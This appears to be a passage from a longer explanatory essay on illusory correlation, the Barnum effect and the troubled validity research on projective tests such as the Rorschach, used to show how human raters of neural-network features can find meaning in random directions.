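Researchers have done little work on preventing illusory correlations. Watts and colleagues note that telling people about other biases, such as hindsight bias, has mostly failed to reduce them, and they knew of no test of this approach for illusory correlations. King and Koehler warned their students that the handwriting might reveal nothing, but the warning did not protect them. Teaching people to compare base rates, which would force them to consider all four cells, is a promising idea, but nobody had tested it in an experiment when Watts and colleagues wrote. They do cite an encouraging 2011 result in which illusions weakened once people understood the conditions that produce them. Later training has also reduced false impressions of cause and effect, but one version made people more doubtful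 of a real effect too, which in signal detection terms would be a stricter criterion rather than better sensitivity.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

People can also trust an interpretation because it is true of them, even if it is true of almost everyone. In a study published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students in his class a questionnaire, and a week later gave each of them a personality sketch supposedly based on their answers. The students rated how well the sketch captured their character on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average was about 4.3. Forer then revealed that they had all received the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book. One statement was that the reader is sometimes sociable and at other times wary and reserved.

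Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. The students were probably right that the sketch described them. Their mistake was to treat its accuracy as evidence that the questionnaire worked, and a little arithmetic shows how weak that evidence was. Suppose that each statement in a genuine, individual sketch has a 95% chance of being true of the reader, while each statement in an all-purpose sketch has a 90% chance. If the statements are independent, a reader who finds all 13 to be true has evidence for a genuine sketch of only

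(0.95 / 0.90)¹³ ≈ 2

or 2 to 1. A specific claim that is true of 5% of people would be far more informative if it turned out to be right. Forer's students could have discovered the trick by exchanging sheets with a neighbour, but each of them had only one sheet and one person to compare it with.

The effect can make people trust a method more than they did before they tried it. King and Koehler describe a study by McKelvie (1990) in which 108 students read the same personality description, which each believed a graphologist had derived from their handwriting. Afterward, they believed in graphology significantly more strongly.

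### Checking only the cases that should fit

Even a person who honestly tries to test an interpretation may choose tests that cannot reveal what is wrong with it. In a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, the experimenter has a secret rule for sets of three numbers and says that 2, 4, 6 obeys it. The player proposes other sets and learns whether each one obeys the rule. Many players suspect that the numbers must go up by two, so they try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. The rule is only that the numbers must increase. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the error, but few of these players try a set that their theory forbids.

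Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha analysed this habit in 1987 and called it the positive test strategy. People who use it examine cases where their hypothesis predicts a "yes", or cases where they already know the outcome occurred. The invented latent labelled "deadlines for payment" was in fact active on "by" before any point in time. The diagram shows how an explanation and a latent's real activity can overlap, and its letters mean the same as in the clinician's table.

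```
+--------------------------------------------------------+
| All passages                                           |
|   +--------------------------+                         |
|   | Explanation applies      |                         |
|   |             +------------+-------------+           |
|   |      B      |     A      |      C      |     D     |
|   +-------------+------------+             |           |
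|                 | Latent is active         |           |
|                 +--------------------------+           |
+--------------------------------------------------------+
```

Of the two passages that the scorer got wrong, "Your rent is due on the first" belongs in B and "She had finished the painting by noon" in C. Each way of choosing passages leaves one of these errors out of sight:

| Passages checked | Areas covered | Error that stays hidden |
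|---|---|---|
| Only those where the explanation applies | A and B | C: the latent is also active elsewhere |
| Only those where the latent is active | A and C | B: the explanation also covers inactive passages |

If an explanation is too narrow, covering only some of the inputs that activate a latent, then testing inputs that fit the explanation will never reveal the error, because all of them activate the latent. Wason's players were in this position. An explanation can also be too broad, covering every input that activates the latent and others that don't. Checking whether activating inputs fit the explanation won't reveal that error. A rater who sees only top-activating examples is making this second kind of check, so an explanation as broad as "English text" could pass it perfectly.

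Klayman and Ha did not regard the strategy as foolish, and they distinguished it from a wish to be proved right. A positive test can easily prove a hypothesis wrong, and when the property is rare it is often the most efficient way to do so. Suppose a latent is active on 20 passages out of 1,000 and its explanation applies to 20, but only ten passages are in both groups. Testing a passage where the explanation applies then has a 10 in 20 chance of exposing an error. Testing one where it does not apply has only a 10 in 980 chance, or about 1%, so testing those passages at random would find errors slowly. Checking the passages where the explanation applies and those where the latent is active finds both kinds of error without much searching through D.

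### Why agreement is not enough

Clinicians who doubted a sign could ask their colleagues, who would usually have confirmed it. The Chapmans' students also agreed with the clinicians, although the material they saw was random. If a common association leads everyone to the same answer, a second opinion adds little evidence.

Research on handwriting shows that people can agree on an interpretation that is wrong. King and Koehler cite studies in which untrained people consistently took untidy handwriting as a sign of depression, which it was not, and in which writers knew how to change their handwriting to seem more methodical or original to such judges. In Geoffrey Dean's (1992) review of more than 200 studies, which they also cite, graphologists' interpretations correlated at 0.42 with one another, and those of untrained judges at 0.30. When all the writers had copied the same text, so that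 judges could not infer personality from the content, the correlation between interpretations and personality was 0.12 even on a generous estimate.

A simple model shows what these figures imply. Suppose that each judge's rating of a writer is

rating = vT + sS + uE

where T is the writer's real trait, S is the impression that the handwriting makes on everybody and E is the judge's own quirks. If the three are independent and all the quantities are scaled to have a variance of 1, then a judge's validity is v, but the correlation between two judges is v² + s². Accurate perception and shared illusion contribute to agreement in exactly the same way. With a validity of 0.12 and an agreement of 0.42, v² is about 0.014 and s² about 0.406, so shared impressions would account for some 97% of the agreement. This is only a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of studies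 and personality tests are themselves imperfect, but allowing for these problems would have to change it enormously to make the agreement reassuring.

Several signs can seem to confirm each other because people give them similar meanings. In King and Koehler's example, a graphologist takes a regular rhythm in handwriting to mean reliability and carefully dotted i's to mean conscientiousness. The similarity between these traits may lead the graphologist to overestimate how often the two signs occur together and then treat each as confirmation of the other, without learning anything about the writer.

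Adding more judges makes the ratings look better without making them much more accurate, because averaging removes each judge's quirks but keeps the impression they share. In the model, the average rating of ten graphologists would have a reliability of 0.88, which most psychologists would consider high, but a correlation of 0.17 with the writers' personalities.

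## What happened when projective tests were checked for validity?

Researchers checked projective tests by comparing the results with independent facts about the people who had taken them, because clinicians' agreement about the tests could not show that they worked. The findings mattered because the tests were widely used. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) cites a 1995 survey in which 82% of clinical psychologists said they gave the Rorschach at least occasionally, and an estimate that six million Rorschachs were given each year.

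Projective tests rest on the idea that people draw on their own personality when they interpret ambiguous material, so an interpreter can infer their personality from their responses. Lilienfeld and colleagues consider it fairly uncontroversial that personality and experience influence what people see. It is much less certain that anyone can infer what is in a person's mind from their drawing of a man with large eyes.

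### The three tests

The Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published his inkblot test in 1921. The examiner shows the person ten symmetrical inkblots, one at a time, and asks what each looks like. The examiner then goes through the cards again, asking where the person saw each thing and what made it look that way. Scoring and interpretation take another hour and a half to two hours. The examiner scores more than 100 characteristics, such as whether the person used the whole blot or a small detail, whether colour or shading influenced the answer, and whether the blot has the shape of the object named. In the most popular scoring system, seeing an object and its reflection counts as a sign of narcissism, and a high share of badly fitting shapes suggests psychotic thinking.

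The Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan developed in the 1930s, uses pictures of ambiguous situations. One card shows a young woman grasping the shoulders of a young man who seems to be pulling away, and another is blank. The person being tested makes up a story about each picture, including what led up to the scene, how it will end and what the characters think and feel. Murray assumed that people identify with the main character. He recommended using about 20 of the 31 cards, but most examiners use between five and 12, and the choice of cards varies between examiners. Standard scoring systems exist, but in a survey of nearly 100 psychologists who worked in juvenile and family courts, only 3% used one.

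Human figure drawing tests are quicker, with the Draw-a-Person test taking about five minutes. The test-taker draws one person on a blank sheet and then another of the opposite sex. Many clinicians look for individual signs, following a 1949 book by Karen Machover that linked large eyes to suspiciousness, long ties to sexual aggression and heavy shading to aggressive impulses. Others take a global approach, adding up many features of the drawing or judging its overall quality.

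Interpreters of all these tests can explain away almost any result. If an aggressive man tells aggressive stories about the TAT pictures, a clinician can say the stories reveal his character. If a meek man tells the same stories, the clinician can say he is aggressive underneath but afraid to show it. One authority on drawings held that disturbed people may make their figures too large or too small, and their lines too heavy or too light. To check an interpretation fairly, researchers have to decide beforehand which results would count against it.

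### Healthy people who looked ill

A sign of illness is useful only if it is rarer among healthy people. Norms, the scores of a representative group of ordinary people, are supposed to show how rare it is. Sets of random passages serve a similar purpose by showing how often a rater finds meaning where there is none. Without good norms, clinicians can easily see illness in healthy people. In a 1959 study by Little and Shneidman, psychologists rated normal people on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 meant severe disturbance. The average rating was 1.6 when they worked from a case history, 3.3 from the MMPI questionnaire, and 4.8 from the projective TAT.

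The Rorschach lacked good norms for decades. *Roots of the Rorschach controversy* (Garb, Wood and colleagues, 2005) recounts that Bruno Klopfer, the test's leading American promoter from 1940 onwards, openly despised the idea of norms. In 1974 John Exner published the Comprehensive System, with detailed rules for giving and scoring the test, and he later added dozens of pages of norms. Many psychologists believed that Exner had finally made the Rorschach scientific.

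In 1999 Shaffer, Erdberg and Haroian reported results from 123 adults in California who were not psychiatric patients. About one in six scored in the pathological range on Exner's Schizophrenia Index, and 29% gave at least one reflection response, supposedly a rare sign of narcissism. A false-alarm rate of one in six would ruin the index as a screening test for the general population, even if it caught everyone with schizophrenia. If 1% of people have the illness, the share of positive results that are correct is

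0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/6) ≈ 0.06

or about 6%.

*The Misperception of Psychopathology* (Wood, Nezworski and colleagues, 2001) combined 32 other studies of adults who were not patients and found similar discrepancies, which suggests that the earlier small sample was not unusual. On Exner's norms, for example, an average adult gives answers that fit the blot's shape badly 7% of the time, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. All 15 American samples that reported this score had a higher average, and their overall average was 19%. An international sample of 2,125 people also averaged 19%. In another study, schoolchildren with better than average mental health seemed, by Exner's norms, to have distorted perceptions and faulty reasoning close to psychosis.

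Exner disclosed in 2001 that his sample of 700 adults contained only 479 people, because he had accidentally counted 221 of them twice. Double counting alone would not explain such a large gap. Critics asked for the unpublished studies behind the norms, but learned that Exner's organisation did not have them in a form it could release.

Defenders of the system suggested that Exner's sample had been healthier than the general population, but Exner told the critics that 15% to 20% of its members had at some time sought professional help, for problems ranging from grief to career decisions. Defenders also suggested that people had become more disturbed since the 1970s and 1980s, when Exner collected his data. That would require an enormous increase in psychotic thinking, and Exner's preliminary results from a new sample were close to the old ones. Defenders could fairly point out that questionnaire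 norms also drift, since adults' scores on two MMPI scales rose by 0.5 to 0.75 standard deviations between the original and later norms. But the MMPI's scoring resets the average when new norms come in, so the drift does not make an ordinary person look ill.

Faulty norms could also make a test look more valid than it was. Lilienfeld and colleagues combined studies that tried to detect sexual abuse from children's test results. On the Rorschach, abused children differed from Exner's norms by 0.60 standard deviations, a respectable effect. They differed from other children in the community by 0.23, and from children in psychological treatment for other reasons by only 0.08. A clinician who suspects abuse usually has to distinguish abused children from this last group.

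### Too many scores

Norms are of little use if two psychologists score the same answers differently. Exner maintained that agreement between scorers was above 0.85 for every score in his system, but Wood, Nezworski and Stejskal (1996), in *The Comprehensive System for the Rorschach*, argued that nobody had adequately demonstrated this for most of the scores. Percentage agreement overstates scorers' reliability when a code is rare. If two scorers each assign a code to a random 5% of responses, they will still agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of the responses. When Acklin and colleagues used stricter measures in 2000, about half of the roughly 95 scores they examined fell below 0.85. Agreement on the Schizophrenia Index was 0.45 in one sample and 0.56 in another.

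Agreement between scorers did not guarantee validity either. In a 1996 study, scorers agreed perfectly on how far into the future people's TAT stories extended, but the score was almost unrelated to any measure of personality or mental illness, or even to other measures of how far ahead people think.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach reviewed the statistics of Rorschach research in 1949. He judged that perhaps 90% of the published conclusions were unsubstantiated, meaning that the analyses could not support them, though they might still be true. Researchers had used methods unsuited to the scores, many of which do not follow a normal curve. They had also tested so many scores that some were bound to look important. A researcher who compares two groups on 100 scores at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect five significant differences by chance. For the same reason, a reader with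 100 properties in mind will often find one that recurs in random sentences. Combining scores into ratios and indexes allows many more comparisons.

Cronbach also raised the problem that people may give as many responses as they like. Somebody who gives 28 has twice as many chances to mention something morbid as somebody who gives 14. In a 1993 study of psychiatric patients, the number of responses correlated at 0.25 with the system's index of suicide risk and at 0.60 with its index of excessive watchfulness, so patients who gave more responses tended to look more disturbed. In the 1960s Wayne Holtzman designed a test that avoids this problem by using 45 inkblots and allowing only one response to each. It had good statistical properties, but clinicians largely ignored it.

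A sign that someone notices in old cases needs to be tested on new ones. In 1994 a therapist named Drachnik reported having noticed many protruding tongues in the drawings of sexually abused children. Drachnik then went through 15 years of drawings and found tongues in the work of 14 of 43 abused children but only two of 194 other clients, a very large difference of 1.44 standard deviations. Drachnik speculated that the tongue might be a symbol to ward off danger. Two other studies compared abused children with other children at mental health clinics and found differences of only 0.09 and 0.08 standard deviations.

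Negative results like these are also less likely to be published. When Lilienfeld and colleagues pooled the research on child sexual abuse across the three tests, the average effect was 0.51 standard deviations in published studies and 0.24 in unpublished ones. A psychologist who read only the journals would therefore have overestimated how well the tests worked.

### Matching descriptions to people

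Klopfer thought clinicians could validate the Rorschach themselves by interpreting a patient's responses without knowing anything else about the patient, then checking whether the interpretation fitted the case notes. Forer's students did much the same with their identical personality sketches, and most found an excellent fit. To learn anything from a good fit, the clinician would also need to know how well the interpretation fitted other patients.

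Blind matching, which the British psychologist Philip Vernon championed in the 1930s, provides this comparison. An interpreter describes several people from their test responses alone. A judge then tries to match the shuffled descriptions to independent sketches of the same people, perhaps written by their teachers or therapists. A description that would suit anyone doesn't help the judge. The same design would work for explanations of features.

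Chance produces some correct pairs. With five people there are 120 possible pairings, so the probabilities for a judge who guesses are easy to count:

| Correct pairs out of five | Number of pairings | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 36.7% |
| 1 | 45 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 10 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8% |

A judge cannot get exactly four of the five pairs right, because the remaining description would have to be correct too. A judge who guesses gets one pair right on average, however many people the set contains. With five people, a guessing judge gets three or more pairs right 9% of the time, so an experimenter needs many sets.

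Judges in early matching studies of the Rorschach often did better than chance, which is evidence that the responses contain some information about the people who gave them. But a judge can find the right person from a single detail. If one person in the group is much better educated than the others, a rich vocabulary may give that person away, and the rest of the description then gets undeserved credit. In 1948 Cronbach proposed a stricter design in which judges decide separately whether each statement fits each person, including those the interpreter wasn't describing. If "finds it hard to trust others" fit the right person 80% of the time and the wrong people 75% of the time, it would usually be true but would barely distinguish the right person from the others.

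In a 1964 study by Golden, clinicians described people's personalities more accurately when they had TAT stories as well as basic facts such as age. However, the basic facts did not include whether someone was a psychiatric patient. The stories may have helped only by revealing this, since a clinician who knew it could do fairly well by listing traits that most patients share.

In a related 1954 study, Holtzman and Sells gave Klopfer and other leading interpreters the test scores of cadets from a flight training school and asked them to pick out those with obvious personality disturbances. The experts did no better than chance. Training did not reliably help with drawings either. In a 1975 study by Levenberg, clinicians with doctorates correctly classified 72% of children as normal or abnormal from their drawings of their families, while trainees and hospital secretaries both scored 61%.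 An expert who had written two books on the technique scored 47%, slightly below chance.

### What the tests add

Even a valid test may give a clinician no new information. Incremental validity is what a measurement adds to information already available by simpler means, such as an interview, a questionnaire or the patient's age. It is especially important for the Rorschach, which takes two to three hours of a professional's time.

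To measure what a projective test adds, researchers can ask psychologists to make the same judgement with and without it. Whitehead (1985) gave judges the MMPI, the Rorschach or both, and asked them to distinguish between several groups of patients, such as those with bipolar disorder and those with schizophrenia. Wildman and Wildman (1975) used the MMPI and the TAT in a similar way, asking clinical psychologists to tell psychiatric patients from nurses of the same age and education.

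| Study | MMPI alone | Projective test alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitehead (Rorschach) | 76% | 58% | 74% |
| Wildman and Wildman (TAT) | 88% | 57% | 80% |

In both studies the psychologists would have done at least as well without the projective test. The drop in accuracy in Whitehead's study was not statistically significant, but several other studies also found that judges were less accurate when they received Rorschach results.

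It may seem odd that more information should make a judgement worse, but this will happen if the judge gives weak evidence too much weight. Suppose that a questionnaire score correlates at 0.5 with some trait and that an inkblot score correlates with neither the trait nor the questionnaire. A clinician who gives the two equal weight will make judgements that correlate with the trait at

(0.5 + 0) / √2 ≈ 0.35

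A clinician who ignored the inkblots would stay at 0.5.

Results were somewhat better when researchers used a statistical formula, which can give a weak score very little weight. Adding a Rorschach index of thought disorder to a clinical interview improved predictions of future psychotic symptoms. Adding the Rorschach Prognostic Rating Scale to intelligence tests and an MMPI scale improved predictions of how well patients would respond to treatment. By 2000, independent researchers had replicated only the finding about treatment. Adding Exner's Depression Index to the MMPI raised the correlation with diagnoses of depression from 0.33 to 0.35, a gain that hardly justifies two hours of work.

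Defenders have long argued that such studies underestimate the Rorschach, because a skilled clinician interprets the scores together with everything else known about the patient. This objection is reasonable for studies of isolated scores, but Whitehead's judges had whole Rorschach records and the MMPI as well. Garb's 2003 review found that a score with little or no validity of its own did not gain any when clinicians combined it with other information.

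### What passed in 2000

Lilienfeld and colleagues did not ask whether projective tests as a whole are valid, because a single test can yield both good and bad scores. They accepted a score only if it had a consistent relationship with a specific symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait, in several rigorous studies, by independent groups of researchers. A small number passed:

| Test | What the supported scores help to assess |
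|---|---|
| Rorschach | Thought disorder; schizophrenia and borderline personality disorder; response to treatment; dependent behaviour |
| TAT | Need for achievement; borderline personality disorder; history of child sexual abuse (one scale only) |
| Human figure drawings | Whether someone has a psychological disorder, but only roughly and from the drawing as a whole |

The large majority of Rorschach and TAT scores did not pass the validity checks. The evidence for drawings was weaker still, and no individual sign passed. An earlier review had examined 30 of Machover's signs and found support for two. Clinicians may also have been mistaking poor drawing for poor mental health. In 1958 Feldman and Hunt asked art teachers which parts of the body are hardest to draw, then had clinicians assess 65 students' drawings. The clinicians tended to see worse adjustment in the parts that were harder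 to draw (a correlation of −0.53).

Scores that passed were not necessarily ready for use with patients. Most still lacked adequate norms, and nobody had measured how consistently ordinary clinicians scored them. Although the three criteria were strict, as defenders complained, a projective test could meet them. One example is the Washington University Sentence Completion Test, in which people complete 36 sentence openings, such as "If my mother". Jane Loevinger repeatedly revised its items and scoring rules in light of new data, and it did well in independent studies of personality development, but few clinicians used it.

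### The defence of the Rorschach

Some defenders of the Rorschach cited the number of clinicians who had found it helpful. Irving Weiner and two colleagues asked in 2002 how likely it was that so many psychologists in so many countries had relied on nothing but illusory correlation. The Chapmans' experiments show how illusory correlation can produce such a consensus, and the Depression Index is an example from practice. According to Garb and colleagues, thousands of psychologists used it in the 1990s to screen millions of patients without noticing that its scores had little or nothing to do with depression.

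Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2013) offered a much better defence in *The validity of individual Rorschach variables*, which reviewed the published evidence on each of the 65 main scores in Exner's system. They rated the support as excellent for 13 scores, good for 17, modest for ten, and little or none for 13. Nobody had done a relevant study of the remaining 12. An excellent rating required an average correlation of at least 0.33 with the criterion, and enough evidence that more than 50 unpublished null results would be needed to overturn it.

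These results are more favourable than those of the 2000 review, although Mihura and colleagues noted that they were less positive than Exner's manual. The average correlation was 0.27 with external criteria, such as diagnoses and observers' ratings, but only 0.08 with self-reports. Defenders can plausibly reply that the Rorschach does not measure what people know about themselves. That reply would be less convincing if they also cited the occasional high correlation with a questionnaire as support, as some proponents of the TAT have done.

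The critics changed their minds about part of the test. Garb had called in 1999 for a moratorium on many uses of the Rorschach, but in *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices* (2015), Wood, Garb and colleagues accepted compelling evidence that four groups of scores are related to cognitive ability, cognitive impairment and thought disorder, and they endorsed some practical uses of these scores. They remained doubtful about scores for emotion and personality, and reanalysed the evidence on four of them, including unpublished dissertations. Their validity estimates were much lower than Mihura's for two of the scores, a difference they attributed mainly to publication bias, but similar or higher for the other two. Mihura and colleagues replied that the new analyses contained errors and that many of the dissertations were of poor quality.

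In 2016, Tibon Czopp and Zeligman also criticised the method when it gave unfavourable results for the other 13 scores, though they accepted its evidence for the supported ones. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues pointed out in *On Conducting Construct Validity Meta-Analyses for the Rorschach* that both sets of results came from the same method.

The scores for thought disorder probably did well because they require so little interpretation. People with schizophrenia often speak in a disorganised way and misperceive things. When someone gives a rambling, illogical account of an inkblot, or sees a shape that nobody else can find there, the examiner is observing the problem directly. A psychiatrist might notice the same disordered speech in an interview. Linking a reflection seen in an inkblot to narcissism also requires an assumption about what the reflection symbolises, and the evidence for such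 assumptions is usually poor. Scores that combine many responses also have an advantage over a single sign, because accidental features of individual responses tend to cancel out.

The Schizophrenia Index belongs to this successful group. Psychotic patients scored higher on it, on average, than others did. But Exner's cutoff still put too many healthy people in the pathological range, as in the California results, so a score that distinguishes groups can still have a cutoff that misclassifies too many individuals.

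After Exner died in 2006, Mihura, Meyer and other researchers, most of whom had worked with him, developed the Rorschach Performance Assessment System (R-PAS) to replace his system. They kept scores that had research support, introduced new norms and asked people for two or three responses to each card, which reduces the advantage of being talkative. Mihura and Meyer (2018), in *Introduction to R-PAS*, present it as an answer to the main criticisms of Exner's system, though as its developers they are not neutral judges. Some psychologists still use the Rorschach, but its use in court remains contested. Areh and colleagues argued in 2022 that it falls short of the standards for legal evidence, and defenders replied that these critics had misunderstood the test and neglected 20 years of research. This newer work on inkblots does not support interpreting large eyes in a drawing as a sign of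 suspicion.

### The checks that exposed the failures

Clinicians could use these tests for a whole career without discovering which scores were worthless. Researchers found out by:

- giving the tests to healthy people and counting the signs of illness
- having several people score the same responses, with an allowance for chance agreement
- repeating promising findings on new people, in independent laboratories
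- looking for unpublished results
- asking judges to match descriptions to people without knowing whose they were
- comparing judgements made with the test and without it

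## Do random features look meaningful to human raters?

Human raters can find a random direction as meaningful as a neuron, at least when they judge it by its top-activating examples. Researchers can measure how often raters see meaning in random directions by showing them the top examples of a direction that there is no reason to think the network uses, and counting how often they report a meaning. Researchers used a similar check for the Rorschach test, giving it to healthy people to see how often their results suggested illness.

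Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that, in image networks, the images scoring highest on a random direction were related in meaning, much like those that most activate a neuron. Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found neurons interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* (2017), as quoted in the blog post *Link/Paper*, describes experience that fits both results, in which random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

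### Neurons against random directions

In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured the effect in BERT, a language model. In their pilot work on one collection of text, many neurons in the model's final layer seemed to have clear meanings, but many of those meanings disappeared when they checked a different collection. They used four collections for the main study: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia generally, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

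Each list contained ten sentences from a single collection. These were either a neuron's top-activating sentences, the top-scoring sentences for a random direction, or sentences drawn at random. Two annotators read each list and noted any property that at least three sentences shared. The annotators were members of the research team and knew which collection a list came from, but not which kind of list it was.

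The samples were small and the paper gives no margins of error, so the table adds 95% Wilson intervals, which show the range of true rates that fit the counts reasonably well.

| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | 95% interval | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) | 61% to 91% | 22 of 25 (88%) |
| Top examples of a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) | 66% to 91% | 33 of 33 (100%) |
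| Drawn at random | 4 of 29 (14%) | 5% to 31% | 15 of 29 (52%) |

Treating "both found a pattern" as a "yes" gives a d′ for each comparison:

neurons against random sentences: z(20/25) − z(4/29) ≈ 0.84 + 1.09 ≈ 1.9

neurons against random directions: z(20/25) − z(27/33) ≈ 0.84 − 0.91 ≈ −0.07

The annotators could tell top examples from random sentences about as well as Anna and Ben could tell signal from noise in the earlier example. But their answers didn't help distinguish a neuron from a random direction. A study that tested only neurons would have reported that 80% of them were meaningful, with no sign of a problem in its data.

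The study was too small to rule out a modest advantage for neurons over random directions, like the one reported for image networks. An interval for the difference runs from neurons doing 23 percentage points worse to 18 points better. The results also varied with the text. Both annotators found a pattern in 42 of the 46 lists of top examples from Quora and the two Wikipedia collections, but in only five of the 12 from novels.

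### How often the annotators imagined a pattern

The lists of random sentences show how often annotators found a pattern when the network had not selected the sentences. At least one annotator found a pattern in 15 of the 29 lists, or 52% (interval 34% to 69%). Annotators said "yes" in 19 of the 58 individual judgements of these lists, or 33%. The 33% rate is close to the rates at which people saw faces in pure noise when an experimenter had led them to expect faces.

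Some of these patterns may have been real coincidences, since, as Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest, their collections favour certain topics.

Other patterns probably came from the annotators themselves. If two annotators each said "yes" to a third of the random lists independently, both would say "yes" to about 11% of them. The observed figure was 14%, barely more than chance would predict. Even when both said "yes", they might have had different patterns in mind, whereas the Chapmans' students all saw the same false signs. Requiring both annotators to say "yes" therefore helped screen out imaginary patterns in random sentences, cutting the false-alarm rate from 33% to 14%. It helped little with random directions, where the rate fell only from 91% to 82%.

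Annotators also differed in how readily they reported a pattern. One recorded 23 patterns across 40 directions and another recorded 40 patterns across 25, though they did not all see the same lists. People also make simple mistakes. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time when asked whether images showed clear-cut things such as lizards. At that error rate, most positive answers for a rare property would be false alarms.

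### A real pattern credited to the wrong thing

When annotators said that the top sentences had something in common, they were mostly right. The same annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so imagined patterns cannot explain the result for random directions. The patterns they found in top sentences also covered more of the ten sentences, averaging 6.8 for neurons and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 for random sentences.

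The error is to go from "these ten sentences are all about songs" to "this neuron represents songs". Anyone can check the first claim by reading the sentences. The second is about what the neuron does on every input, and perhaps about what the rest of the network does with its output, so ten top examples are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues grade such claims on a scale that runs from a feature's presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. Claims near the top require somebody to change the feature and measure what happens to the network's behaviour, so reading examples isn't enough to support them.

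Neuron 221 is not unusual in seeming to mean something different in each collection. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per annotated neuron across the four collections.

A random direction in BERT still reflects what the model has learned, because it mixes the 768 numbers that BERT computes for a sentence. Comparing neurons with random directions can therefore show that a neuron is no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of neurons, but it can't show that BERT has learned nothing meaningful. Testing whether the patterns depend on learning at all requires a network with random weights.

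### Why almost any direction has a theme

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two explanations besides annotator error: similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, and the four collections of sentences occupy separate regions of it. The collections form distinct clusters on a two-dimensional map of the activations, and a simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from with high accuracy.

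An invented example with two dimensions instead of 768 shows how these properties produce a theme. Suppose each collection contains two groups of similar sentences, and we score them on two arbitrary directions, A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.8, 0.6). The highest score in each collection is in bold.

| Collection | Group of sentences | Position | Score on A | Score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Meanings of songs | (1, 6) | **5.4** | 4.4 |
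| Questions | Physics problems | (4, 3) | 4.8 | **5.0** |
| Novels | Taking things out of pockets | (7, 3) | **6.6** | 7.4 |
| Novels | Flirting | (9, 1) | 6.2 | **7.8** |

A rater who tests direction A on questions will conclude that it represents songs, while one who tests it on novels will conclude that it represents pockets. Direction B seems to represent physics or flirting, depending on the text. All four lists have a clear theme, even though both directions are random. Some sentences must lie furthest along any direction, and they resemble each other because the model places similar sentences close together.

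In 768 dimensions, two sentences can both score highly on a direction and still be far apart, so the researchers checked whether top examples are neighbours. They compared the similarities among a direction's top ten sentences with the similarities between each of those sentences and its ten nearest neighbours in the whole space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between these two sets of similarities averaged 0.026 for lists in which annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for lists in which they had not. The difference is statistically clear (p = 0.0004) and matches the prediction, but both averages are tiny. These results support the idea that closeness contributes to the patterns better than they support the paper's conclusion that closeness is the main source.

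Unusual sentences also appear on many neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about the word "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song was among the top ten for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons, and the 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. A rater who looked at several neurons could see the same odd questions about lyrics repeatedly. Still, the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and even when they removed the most distant 10%.

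BERT does have some directions with a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four collections into fifths by a neuron's activation, then counted how often a given word appeared in each fifth. By chance, the count would rise or fall steadily across all five only 1.7% of the time. It did so for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four. If the collections were independent, a pair would do so in all four by chance about once in 13 million.

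The words that most often behaved this way included "can", "is" and "are". A rater looking for a theme in ten sentences is unlikely to suggest that "can" appears slightly more often than usual. Raters who rely on top examples can therefore miss a neuron's meaning and see one that isn't there.

### Asking raters to predict

When a rater says they see a pattern, nothing can show that the answer is wrong. Other researchers have instead asked people to use what they saw in the examples to predict how a feature will behave on a new input. Usually the rater chooses between two images, so seeing patterns everywhere doesn't improve their score, and random guessing is right 50% of the time.

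*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used this design to test whether people understand what activates a unit of an image network. Each unit was one of a layer's channels, averaged over the whole image. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the unit. They then saw two copies of another such image, each with a square patch hiding a different part, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, covering the head should reduce its activation more than covering the grass.

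Some participants saw photographs as references, while others saw synthetic images optimised to activate the unit, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. A control group saw no references. Each group had 50 participants. The researchers used practice trials and obvious catch trials to exclude people who were not paying attention.

| What participants had to go on | Correct choices |
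|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Any kind of reference image | 66% to 67% |
| A rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| A rule: cover the plainer area | 63% |

People in the control group, who knew nothing about the unit, were right 60% of the time, because covering an important-looking part of a picture usually reduces any unit's activity. Seeing the reference images added only six or seven points. Without the control group, a score of 67% would have suggested that people understood the units fairly well, even though common sense alone accounted for more than half of the margin above guessing. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the small gain, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers.

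*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a larger experiment with a simpler question. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine at the opposite extreme, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more. More than 1,900 people judged 767 units from nine networks, ranging from the decade-old GoogLeNet to much larger recent models. When the reference images were photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, so larger models and more training data had not made units easier to interpret.

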